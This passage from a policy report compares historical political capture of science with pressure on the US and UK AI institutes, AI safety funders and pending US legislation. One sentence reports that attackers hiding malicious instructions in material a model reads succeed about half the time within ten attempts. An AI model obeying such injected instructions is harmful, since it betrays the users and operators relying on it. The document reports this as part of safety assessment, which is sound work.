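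Losing British support would do more damage. Eight of the 13 people in the secretariat that produced the update worked for the UK institute, and the other five for Mila, an AI research centre in Quebec. The British Crown owns the copyright. Mila could perhaps take over, but Bengio would have to find a government willing to fund the work.

The report by Bengio and colleagues also relies on information from the companies. For example, its estimate that attackers who hide malicious instructions in the material a model reads succeed about half the time within ten attempts is based on results that developers reported for their own models. If American companies stopped publishing such figures, writers in London and Montreal would have less to summarize, regardless of their own governments' views.

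### Institutes in Europe, Canada and Asia

The EU gives its testers the strongest legal position. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission works through its AI Office and has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Repealing the rules would take the agreement of the European Parliament and most member states, so one election in one country could not end the work. But the AI Office both tests and regulates, so companies have more reason to fight its findings. It also depends partly on outside specialists, and in 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help evaluating models.

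South Korea's government opened an AI safety institute inside a state electronics laboratory in November 2024. An AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives the institute a legal basis, but it only allows the science minister to run such a body and does not require it. Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, is part of a government information technology agency and has mainly written guidance on testing AI systems.

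The known budgets are small. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year, less than even the US institute receives. Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute; the state had funded the centre with S$50 million in 2022. Australia set aside A$29.9 million for an institute that began work in 2026 and signed a partnership with the British institute in May of that year.

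The British institute's planned budget for one year is more than Canada has promised over five years. The other institutes could preserve its methods, especially since it has released its main testing software publicly, but none of their budgets would pay for its staff.

### Recruiting scientists from the United States

Several governments saw the American grant cancellations of 2025 as a chance to hire good scientists.

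| Scheme | Money | Intended number of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Aix-Marseille University, March 2025 | €15 million | About 20 |
| EU, "Choose Europe", May 2025 | €500 million for 2025 to 2027 | No single target |
| UK Global Talent Fund, June 2025 | £54 million over five years | 60 to 80 |
| Canada, late 2025 | Up to 1.7 billion Canadian dollars | More than 1,000 |

None of these schemes was designed for AI safety, and most were open to scientists from any country. Japan's government also announced a package of about 100 billion yen in June 2025.

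The number of people who moved is much harder to establish. Almost 300 scientists applied to Aix-Marseille, and the first eight arrived in June 2025. In a poll by *Nature* that March, three quarters of about 1,600 respondents said they were considering leaving the United States, but people who want to leave are more likely to answer such a poll, and considering a move requires no commitment. The targets in the table add up to little more than a thousand posts, a tiny fraction of the American scientific workforce. The number of posts abroad limits how many scientists can go, as it did for the émigré scientists of the 1930s.

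AI safety researchers also have less need to leave the United States than scientists who depend on federal grants, because companies and philanthropists pay for most of their work. A government that wants to hire them has to compete with company salaries. The UK institute has had some success, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing leading specialists into government for lower pay. But it opened an office in San Francisco in 2024, because many of the people and companies it needs are there.

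### What other countries cannot replace

Even if researchers move abroad, the most capable models belong to American companies, and the US government can restrict who uses them. As written, the Commerce Department's brief ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 also covered British government testers. Britain's minister told the Lords that officials were in touch with Washington about the ban. That October, the UK institute began evaluating the newest models after "work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). British testing may therefore now depend in practice on Washington's consent, although no law requires it.

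Computing power is just as concentrated. In one quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more than a hundred times as much on it as the UK institute was due to receive in a year. Public institutes can afford to test a finished model but not to train one of comparable size, which limits their research on how dangerous behaviour develops during training.

Staff are concentrated in American companies too, though some work abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its safety researchers already live under British law. An American parent company would still control their employer and its computers.

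A British or Japanese laboratory that lost access to American models could keep working on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK institute found in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The estimate covers only cyber skills, and the gap could be wider on other tasks. This fallback also depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their models openly.

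International agreements could give testers a firmer right of access, but countries that dislike an agreement can often block it. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists checks by independent experts among its four aims. The G20 decides by consensus, so the United States or China could refuse the compact or insist on vaguer wording.

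The UN General Assembly votes by majority, which makes it harder for a single government to block its decisions. In February 2026 it appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. But the Assembly cannot order a company to hand over a model, so the panel's 40 scientists rely mostly on what developers and national institutes choose to publish.

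## What the cases share and which warning signs came first

A change of name is a poor guide to what will happen to a research field, and so are most single events. The British government removed the word "safety" from its AI institute's name in 2025, but ministers have since promised the institute more money. The CDC stopped funding nearly all research on guns after 1996 without changing its name. Comparing the cases helps, although they differ enormously in severity, from Soviet police shooting scientists to Canadian officials making reporters wait.

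| Case | Lever | Stated reason | Lost | Spared | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics | Party ban and dismissals, after earlier arrests | Genetics was "idealistic" and did not feed people | Teaching, textbooks, laboratory strains, several thousand jobs or ranks | Some plant breeding under other names, a few geneticists in defence laboratories | 1948 to 1964 | Khrushchev's fall |
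| Soviet physics | Planned conference to condemn "idealists" | Western theories contradicted Marxism | Almost nothing | Theories, posts, the bomb project | November 1948 to April 1949 | The party postponed the conference, probably because of the bomb |
| German science | Civil service law | Restoring a professional civil service | About one in seven physicists and chemists, nearly one in five mathematicians | Most theories | 1933 to 1945 | Defeat in war |
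| US gun research | Budget rider, $2.6 million moved | The CDC was campaigning against guns | Nearly all CDC gun studies, many future researchers | Justice Department studies, counts of gun deaths | 1996 to 2019 | A deal between both parties in Congress |
| Canadian government science | Interviews only by permission | Ministers answer to Parliament for their departments | Quick public access to scientists | Publication in journals | 2007 to 2015 | An election |
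| US misinformation research | Subpoenas, lawsuits, cancelled grants, visa bans | Researchers helped officials censor Americans | Stanford's election work, many grants | The University of Washington's centre, child safety research | Since 2023 | Not over, though a judge dismissed the lawsuit against the researchers |
| US research grants | Cancellations, political appointees in grant review | Grants served DEI and not the president's priorities | More than 2,000 grants, some later restored | Most of the NSF and NIH budgets | Since 2025 | Not over, though courts restored some grants |
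| US AI institute | New names, changes of director, halt on publication | Security comes first, and results could help attackers | Fairness as a subject for partners, public evaluations of American models | Testing, access to models | Since 2025 | Not over |
| Chinese AI companies | Compulsory content tests | Protecting the nation and consumers | Candid answers about politics | Research on weapons risks and loss of control | Since 2023 | Not over |
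| Anthropic | Supply-chain designations | The company might disable or alter Claude | Pentagon contracts, perhaps joint nuclear safety tests | The company's own research | Since February 2026 | Not over, though a court struck down one designation |
| UK AI institute | New name, shorter list of subjects | Focus on serious security risks | Research on discrimination | Staff, testing, publication | Since February 2025 | The new name remains |

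Soviet physics and the UK institute survived nearly intact. These two cases, along with the surviving parts of other fields, help test four common claims about how political capture works.

### Vague rules deter more work than they forbid

The Dickey Amendment is the clearest case of a restriction reducing research it did not prohibit. Congress barred the CDC from spending money on gun control advocacy, and the CDC stopped funding nearly all gun research. The American word lists also affected people they did not cover. Economists at universities that depend on federal money used fewer flagged words, even in papers without federal funding.

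Rohner and colleagues also recorded what universities did, using a tracker kept by the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. Of the 376 American universities in their data, 208 had closed or renamed a diversity office, removed diversity language from a website or taken some similar step since January 2023. Of these, 116 were in states that had passed no law restricting diversity programmes. Many were probably reacting to the federal government instead, so the figure does not show how much of this caution was voluntary.

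The NIH is the main exception, since it worked under almost the same wording as the CDC and still funded gun research. Economists at the less dependent universities are another, since they could read the same word lists and did not change what they wrote. In both cases there was little to lose by misjudging the rule. A vague rule seems to deter lawful work mainly when an agency or university could lose far more by misjudging it than the work is worth.

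Clear rules can be more destructive than vague ones. The Soviet ban of 1948 was clear, and it ended the open teaching of genetics within weeks.

### Strategic value protects a field but brings secrecy

The Soviet bomb project probably saved physicists from a public condemnation, and geneticists who kept studying heredity at the height of the ban worked in closed defence laboratories. Similarly, the US institute's tests of whether AI models can help with weapons and cyberattacks survived the repeal of Biden's order, but officials then reportedly told the institute to stop publishing evaluations because the results could help attackers.

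Strategic value has protected work more reliably than people. In 1933 the German army wanted to use Fritz Haber's institute for chemical weapons research. Its interest kept the institute open but did not protect the staff the government had ordered Haber to dismiss. Strategic value also helps only if leaders believe the field can produce results. Genetics mattered greatly to the Soviet Union because food was short, but Soviet leaders thought Lysenko's methods would raise harvests sooner.

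Secrecy does not always follow, since the UK institute has "security" in its name and still publishes general findings about named American models. A field can also escape political capture without having any military use, as Soviet linguistics did when one of its dissenters reached Stalin. And military value can itself attract pressure, as it did when the Pentagon fought Anthropic over the terms for a model it wanted.

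### Young fields with few funders fall fastest

Stanford's observatory lost most of its team within a year and a half of the first congressional demands. The University of Washington's centre survived, though it was just as young and also began with a single large gift. Much older institutions and fields have fallen faster than Stanford's observatory. Germany's long-established universities began losing professors within months of Hitler taking power, and Soviet genetics was banned in a single month, after more than a decade of attacks.

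An organization's youth does matter in one practical way, because its staff are also new and have weak job protection. This is why the cuts to probationary workers in February 2025 threatened the US institute so severely.

Dependence on one funder matters more than seniority. Rohner and colleagues tested whether economists' retreat from flagged words was better explained by the federal share of their university's research money or by the total federal dollars it received. When they included both in the same calculation, each standard deviation of extra federal share went with a further drop of 2.1 percentage points in papers using the flagged words, while a larger total did not predict a drop. Among universities with a lot of federal money, economists therefore retreated less at those with plenty of other income. Rohner and colleagues also found no clear difference between junior and senior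 economists, so the retreat did not come only from people without secure jobs.

### A change of government restores money sooner than people

German science departments recovered from wartime bombing much sooner than from the dismissal of their scientists. After Khrushchev fell, Soviet universities taught genetics again, but Lysenko's followers kept their professorships. In 2026 Congress preserved the CDC's funding for gun research, but the agency had few people left to spend it.

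The cases only partly support the claim that a change of government restores research. Gun research regained federal money during Trump's first term, through a deal in Congress. Courts pushed the NIH to restore grants while the administration that had cancelled them was still in office. Canada fits the claim better, because the new government let scientists speak within weeks. Even so, most of those surveyed two years later still feared retaliation for raising a danger in public. Researchers can also return fairly quickly if there are jobs for them. Five years after Congress agreed on new money for gun research, hundreds of scholars attended the field's conference.

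Trust may recover on a different schedule from money or staff. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model of a grant agency that people suspect of political bias. Scientists in the model can review proposals as usual, refuse to review, flood the agency with extra proposals, or both refuse and flood. They tend to copy whichever choice is working well for others. The agency replaces missing reviewers with AI, and members of the public accept the AI reviews, reject them, or sue.

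The shortage of reviewing that AI has to fill is *r* + 1.5*p*, where *r* is the share of scientists who refuse to review and *p* is the share who flood the agency with proposals. If each share is a fifth, the shortage is 0.2 + 0.3, or half the normal workload. The formula does not include public trust, so an agency with enough money and good enough AI can clear its backlog while the public stops believing its decisions, or regain trust while proposals pile up. Raising reviewers' pay in a crisis can make matters worse, because the public may see the money as a bribe.

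The model is a way of thinking about the problem, not a forecast. Ray has not fitted it to data, the NIH and NSF currently forbid AI agents in peer review, and the separation of capacity from trust is partly built into the equations. The results also depend on the simulation method. Every simulated agency ended up with an unmanageable backlog under the standard method, but under a coarser one about half recovered fully and roughly one in six kept processing grants after losing the public's trust.

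### The record of six warning signs

Several of the best-known warning signs are of little use because they are hard to see before the damage happens.

Loyalty tests in hiring often begin at the same time as the loss. The German law of 1933 made ancestry and political history conditions of employment, and dismissals began at once. In the Soviet Union, the Politburo agreed to appoint Lysenko's supporters to the agricultural academy only about two weeks before the session that outlawed genetics. In the clearest false alarm, the Munich chair of theoretical physics went to an opponent of modern theory instead of Heisenberg, but German physicists elsewhere continued to publish on relativity.

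Lists of banned words gave a longer warning. Senator Cruz's staff published their keyword list in October 2024, about six months before the NSF's mass cancellations. Rohner and colleagues report that 130 of the 197 flagged terms journalists later compiled were already on that list. However, the list came from the minority party's staff on one committee, and nobody enforced it until Trump took office.

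The UK renaming was mostly a false alarm, since the institute lost its research on discrimination but kept testing models and publishing results. The American switch to "Super Intelligence" has so far had a similar outcome at the NSF, which now describes itself as a major federal funder of "SI research". Screening individual grants against a list of words is far more dangerous than renaming an institute or a field.

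Delayed or selective reports usually do harm in themselves, because the public needed the information when it was due, but they are a weak sign of worse to come. Canada's interview rules came before cuts to government science, but by then the government was cutting most departments. Canadian officials also stalled an interview about snowfall, which no minister had a reason to suppress. Selective reporting is a more informative sign than delay, because an office that is merely slow should hold back welcome and unwelcome findings alike.

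Political appointees joined the review of American research grants in August 2025, after most of the grant cancellations, so this change was not an early sign of them. It may still have preceded a second loss, since the NSF made far fewer awards than usual in 2026. Johannes Stark's control of Germany's main research fund was closer to a false alarm, because he lost the post in 1936 without having driven modern physics out of the country.

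Investigations of individuals preceded some of the worst losses. Soviet police arrested Vavilov the year after Lysenko denounced him, and Stanford's observatory shrank after House Republicans began their inquiry. But Himmler's staff investigated Heisenberg for about a year and then left him alone, and Kate Starbird's centre at the University of Washington outlasted the same House inquiry. In these cases the reaction of the researcher's employer or patron was a better warning sign than the investigation.

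A leader's departure preceded mass layoffs in one case but not in another. Alex Stamos left the Stanford observatory in November 2023, seven months before the university let most of the team go. Elizabeth Kelly left the US institute in February 2025, and reports of mass layoffs followed within two weeks, but the institute avoided them and later signed agreements with three more companies.

In several cases the earliest sign was instead a public accusation that the researchers were working for the other side. The NRA attacked Kellermann's 1993 study more than two years before Congress passed the rider. Mike Benz accused the election researchers of censorship only months before House Republicans demanded documents. This sign also produces false alarms. Soviet journalists called cybernetics a pseudoscience in the early 1950s, but ten years later officials were praising it. Still, accusations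 are easy to make and public from the start, so researchers can at least notice this sign early.

### Whether AI risk belongs to one party

An accusation of partisanship does more damage when voters already connect a subject with one party. American opinion on AI has moved in that direction, but the more worried party has changed. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) shows that Republicans were more worried from 2021 until the two parties drew level in June 2025.

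By September 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried on two other questions. One is in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, summarized in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The other is in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | 59% |
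| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| AI is developing too quickly | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |

The last two questions differ from the first, so the table does not prove that a gap of more than 20 points opened in a year. The overall level of concern barely changed in that time. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50 percent a year earlier.

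The parties still agree on other questions. About eight in ten adults want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Those opponents were too few to include most Republicans.

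Neither party has a clear advantage in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a *New York Times* and Siena poll from the same month. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of each party's supporters think their own party would handle AI better.

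The parties differ more over what to give up for safety. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

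Congress shows a similar mixture. In mid-September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on a joint AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill within days, but by the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Meanwhile, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, had proposed their own ban on superintelligence and a new federal department for AI (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). If each camp ends up with its own bill, researchers whose findings support one of them will find it harder to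 look neutral.

Agreement about a danger does not by itself protect the people who study it. In 1996 both parties wanted fewer shootings, but they fought over gun control. The equivalent dispute for AI is over regulation, and some research groups have taken a position on it. In a letter of 16 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of organizations asked the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. The signatories crossed party lines, with the conservative Institute for Family Studies alongside the consumer group Public Citizen. They also included FAR.AI, which does technical safety research. A private nonprofit may sign such a letter, whereas a federal agency may not spend public money on a campaign. But a critic could use FAR.AI's signature much as the NRA used the CDC-funded newsletter, to suggest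 that the researchers chose their conclusion before doing the research.

Trust in the government to regulate AI has shifted with control of the White House. In March 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats were again the more sceptical party in February 2026. A federal testing body may therefore have trouble convincing whichever party is out of power, even if both parties fear the same dangers.

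### The signs in late 2026

| Sign | AI safety research, early December 2026 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty tests in hiring | Collin Burns lost the institute's top job after four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. There is no report of tests for ordinary staff. | Moderate |
| Banned words | Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence". No known list screens grants for safety terms. | Low |
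| Delayed or selective reports | Every model the US institute has publicly evaluated since January 2025 is Chinese. | High |
| Appointees in grant review | The rule covers all new federal research grants, but those pay for little AI safety research. | Low |
| Investigations | The FTC's inquiry into AI companies also covers the testing group METR. There is no public record of a congressional subpoena to a safety research group. | Moderate |
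| Vacant leadership | The US institute has had an acting head since July. | Moderate |

Most of these signs concern one small institute, over which the White House has steadily gained influence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A senior Commerce Department official told the site that six months earlier, in about April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the institute.

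If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to manage the institute when he and other officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing. The halt would then look more like an order from one of the institute's managers than outside interference, which would make it harder for staff to resist. The account comes from unnamed officials, one of whom spoke of coordination problems. A government may reasonably want its AI testers close to the people who handle cyberattacks.

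There is also evidence against capture. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), the institute's draft guide to uplift, requests public comment, so outsiders can still criticize its methods. The institute also tests models from more companies than it did under Biden, and it recovered after several of the same signs appeared in early 2025.

The selective reports deserve the most weight because they are already a loss, whatever happens next. They put the institute close to the state Ray describes, in which an agency keeps working but outsiders lose their reasons to believe it. A published evaluation of a named American model would considerably weaken the case that the institute has been captured. Firing a tester over a result, or a keyword list that included terms such as "alignment" or "dangerous capabilities", would strengthen it.

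Outside the institute, the field is less vulnerable to funding cuts than gun research was in 1996. Companies and philanthropists pay for most of it, so no single budget decision could defund it. But the government can still put pressure on the companies, because it is also their customer and can restrict their exports.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

The main weakness of this comparison is that nearly all the cases were included because something went wrong, which makes every warning sign look more reliable than it is.

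Studying only the cases where interference occurred can make a warning sign look much more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 research bodies go through a change of government and 10 of them suffer serious political interference. Eight of those 10 had no permanent director beforehand, but neither did 30 of the 90 that came to no harm. Looking only at the 10 failures would suggest that a vacancy usually comes before interference and is therefore a strong warning sign, yet only 8 of the 38 bodies with vacancies, or about a fifth, suffered interference.

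The Academic Freedom Index (2026), which combines the judgments of 2,357 experts on universities in 179 countries and territories, is the best existing source for a wider comparison. Between 2015 and 2025 academic freedom fell substantially in 50 countries and rose in 9. In the United States, university autonomy fell from 3.3 in 2019 to 1.7 in 2025 on a scale from 0 to 4, a faster drop than in Hungary, India or Türkiye. The decline began in 2020, mostly through actions by state governments, so Trump's second term accounts for only part of it. Angelo Panaro, a co-author of the index, told Chemistry World that Britain and Germany are also on a downward trend (*Academic freedom slides globally, as it takes a nosedive in the US*, 2026).

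The index offers its data as an answer to the conservative criticism that self-governing universities silence dissenters. Countries with more university autonomy also tend to give individual scholars more freedom to research and teach, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. This is evidence against the idea that autonomy generally harms freedom, but it does not settle the criticism. Both scores come from the same survey of scholars, who may be rating a country's universities as good or bad overall, and conformity inside a department is hard to see in a national score.

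A more basic limit is that the index covers universities, while most AI safety research happens in companies, nonprofits and government institutes. It also scores whole countries, so it would miss a government that badly damaged research on one subject and left the rest alone, as Congress did with gun research.

A fair sample would start from changes of government rather than scandals. Researchers would list every change in a set of countries over several decades and choose which fields to follow by a fixed rule, such as size or public funding, before looking at what happened to them. For each field, they would record the warning signs from documents written at the time, then count grants, staff and publications for at least ten years afterwards, both in that field and in similar fields that faced no dispute. Most cases would probably be uneventful, like Britain in July 2024, when a new party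 took office, kept the AI institute it had inherited and left it unchanged for seven months.

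## Protection through varied funding, law and independent governance

No single safeguard protects a research field from every kind of government interference. A private donor can replace a cancelled grant but cannot make a government institute publish its tests. A law that keeps an institute open may still let a minister choose its director. Governments have already challenged most of these safeguards, so there is a record of where each one failed.

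### How many funders a government can reach

A field with several funders can still depend heavily on one of them. Economists measure this concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the funders' shares. If one funder supplies all the money, the index is 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

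Suppose four funders supply 50, 20, 20 and 10 percent of a field's money. The index is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34, equivalent to about 2.9 equal funders. Now suppose the first funder is a ministry and the second is a foundation that the same government can tax or investigate. They could fail together under political pressure, so they count as one source with 70 percent. The index rises to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, or about 1.9 equal funders.

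Philanthropic money for AI safety was just as concentrated in 2025. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists 13 private funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
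| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Concentration index | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The index falls to 0.33, equivalent to about three equal funders, partly because the OpenAI Foundation plans to start giving on a large scale. Both index figures are rough. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers all its work on catastrophic risks, and if $800 million of it went to AI, the 2026 index would be 0.28. On the other hand, some of the funds share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is paying the rest. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders. Counting Moskovitz's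 share of those two funds as Coefficient Giving's money raises the index only to about 0.35.

The US government could put pressure on both of the largest funders, Coefficient Giving because it is based in San Francisco and the OpenAI Foundation because it owns a large stake in a company that sells to the government. If these two are counted as one source, the 2026 index is 0.48, equivalent to about 2.1 funders of equal size. Macroscopic is Swiss and Astralis is legally based in Britain and Sweden, so the US government would find them harder to pressure, but they expect to supply only about 11 percent of the total. New donors have added little diversity. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

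American politicians have already threatened large foundations over issues other than AI safety. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have raised the tax on the largest foundations' investment income from 1.39 percent to 10 percent, but the Senate removed the increase. That August President Trump called for racketeering charges against George Soros, whose Open Society Foundations support liberal causes. The *New York Times* reported that a senior Justice Department official had later told several prosecutors' offices to plan investigations of Soros's foundations. In September Trump signed a memorandum directing investigators to look for the funders of political violence. Paying for violence is a crime, and any government should investigate it, but Open Society denied funding violence, and Trump had called for charges before any investigation had produced evidence.

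None of these measures concerned AI. A federal law also forbids the president and White House staff from asking the tax agency to audit a particular taxpayer, which gives foundations some protection. But the law exempts the attorney general, and a foundation under investigation may become cautious long before a court rules.

Private money is most useful against defunding, although in gun research it arrived late and covered only a small part of the need. It does not make researchers free to say what they like. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation in October 2026 because it found public statements by the recipient "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". A private donor can withdraw support for almost any reason, whereas the First Amendment limits how far the US government can punish grantees for their opinions.

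### Company money and its conflicts

The AI companies' larger spending on safety research creates a conflict of interest, because a company that pays for a study of its own product benefits if the study finds no serious problems. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar conflict because a finding that hurt OpenAI's share price would reduce the foundation's wealth. In June 2026 the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in AI grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them.

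Pooling money can weaken the conflict. The UK institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and charitable funders. No single company can end the project by withdrawing, unless it supplies most of the money. Outsiders cannot check whether one does, because the backers have not published how much each gave.

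Some philanthropists try to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Its staff can then fund work on AI policy without a financial interest in companies the policy would affect. The rule does not reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving for funding.

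The Survival and Flourishing Fund is also offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting rival AI companies to start inspecting each other under independent supervision. Rivals have the expertise to find each other's mistakes and no reason to hide them. These inspections would continue if a government closed its own testing institute, but only as long as the companies agreed to them.

### The bill to put the US institute into law

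President Biden created the US institute without Congress, so President Trump could rename it and narrow its work the same way. If a statute had created it, abolishing it would require another statute.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced H.R. 9363, a bill to do this. According to MeriTalk, Obernolte wants to make the institute's work on evaluations and standards permanent. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026.

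The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary. The center would have to evaluate models from the United States and hostile countries, but companies would take part voluntarily and the center could not regulate them. The director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The commerce secretary would report to Congress every year on the center's budget, its goals and any new AI capabilities that matter for national security.

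The events of 2025 and 2026 are a good test of how much the bill would protect.

| Event | If the bill had already been law |
|---|---|
| Trump repealed Biden's order on AI | The institute would have had its own legal basis |
| The administration renamed the institute twice | The legal name would have stayed the same |
| Most of the staff nearly lost their jobs | Still possible |
| A director was out after four days | Still possible |
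| Officials reportedly stopped public evaluations | Still possible, because publication is optional |

Even a name set in law offers limited protection against relabeling. In September 2025, Trump authorized the Defense Department to use "Department of War" as a secondary title, although its legal name did not change.

The bill is weakest on publication. The director "may" publish evaluations when the director thinks it appropriate, so a superior who wanted to suppress one would only have to persuade or replace the director. Information that a company provides could not become public without its consent, and no government could use it to regulate the company. Companies are more likely to cooperate on those terms, but the bill does not specify whether a test result counts as information the company provided. If it does, a developer could block the publication of an unfavourable evaluation.

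An earlier draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the director to publish standards, guidelines and best practices. The substitute dropped that duty, though the committee's summary describes it as "conforming and technical changes". The substitute also required publications to go through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories, as far as the director finds this practicable. Scientific review can keep out errors, but it also adds a stage at which an unwelcome report can be delayed.

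The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice the institute's 2026 allocation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the sum insufficient. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the 15-person limit on technical experts hired under special pay rules.

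The law would expire five years after taking effect. An expiry date makes Congress check whether a body is still useful, which is a reasonable precaution in a fast-moving field. It also lets opponents close the body by not renewing it, as Congress did with the State Department's Global Engagement Center in 2024.

In August the bill's latest recorded action was still the committee vote, according to the legislation tracker Modern Action. If the House and the Senate do not both pass it by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again, as happened with a similar bill that the committee approved in 2024. In February 2026 four senators, two from each party, introduced a related bill on AI standards and evaluation, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026). Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a larger package that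 would combine legal status for the institute with a provision overriding many state AI laws. The package might get the institute written into law, but it would also tie a proposal that nobody on the committee opposed to one that would be much harder to pass.

### Terms of office after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A director with a fixed term can stay in office when the government changes, but only if the law also limits dismissal. The US commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, but Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, about a year and a half after the Senate confirmed her. He fired her within hours of a weak jobs report, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged.

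Congress used to give some officials stronger protection by allowing the president to remove them only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended this for members of the Federal Trade Commission on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises that power at will. The three dissenting justices replied that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887 and that the Constitution does not mention removal by the president.

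On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which an AI institute founded in 2023 does not have. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove, stay in office during her lawsuit.

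The institute's director might still qualify for protection. The majority was mainly concerned with agencies that issue binding rules, judge cases or sue people, and H.R. 9363 rules out regulation and enforcement. The director would also be a subordinate of the commerce secretary. The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect such "inferior officers", and older rulings allowed it in some cases. Congress could therefore try to add a fixed term and protection from arbitrary dismissal, neither of which is in the bill, but nobody can be confident that the courts would uphold them.

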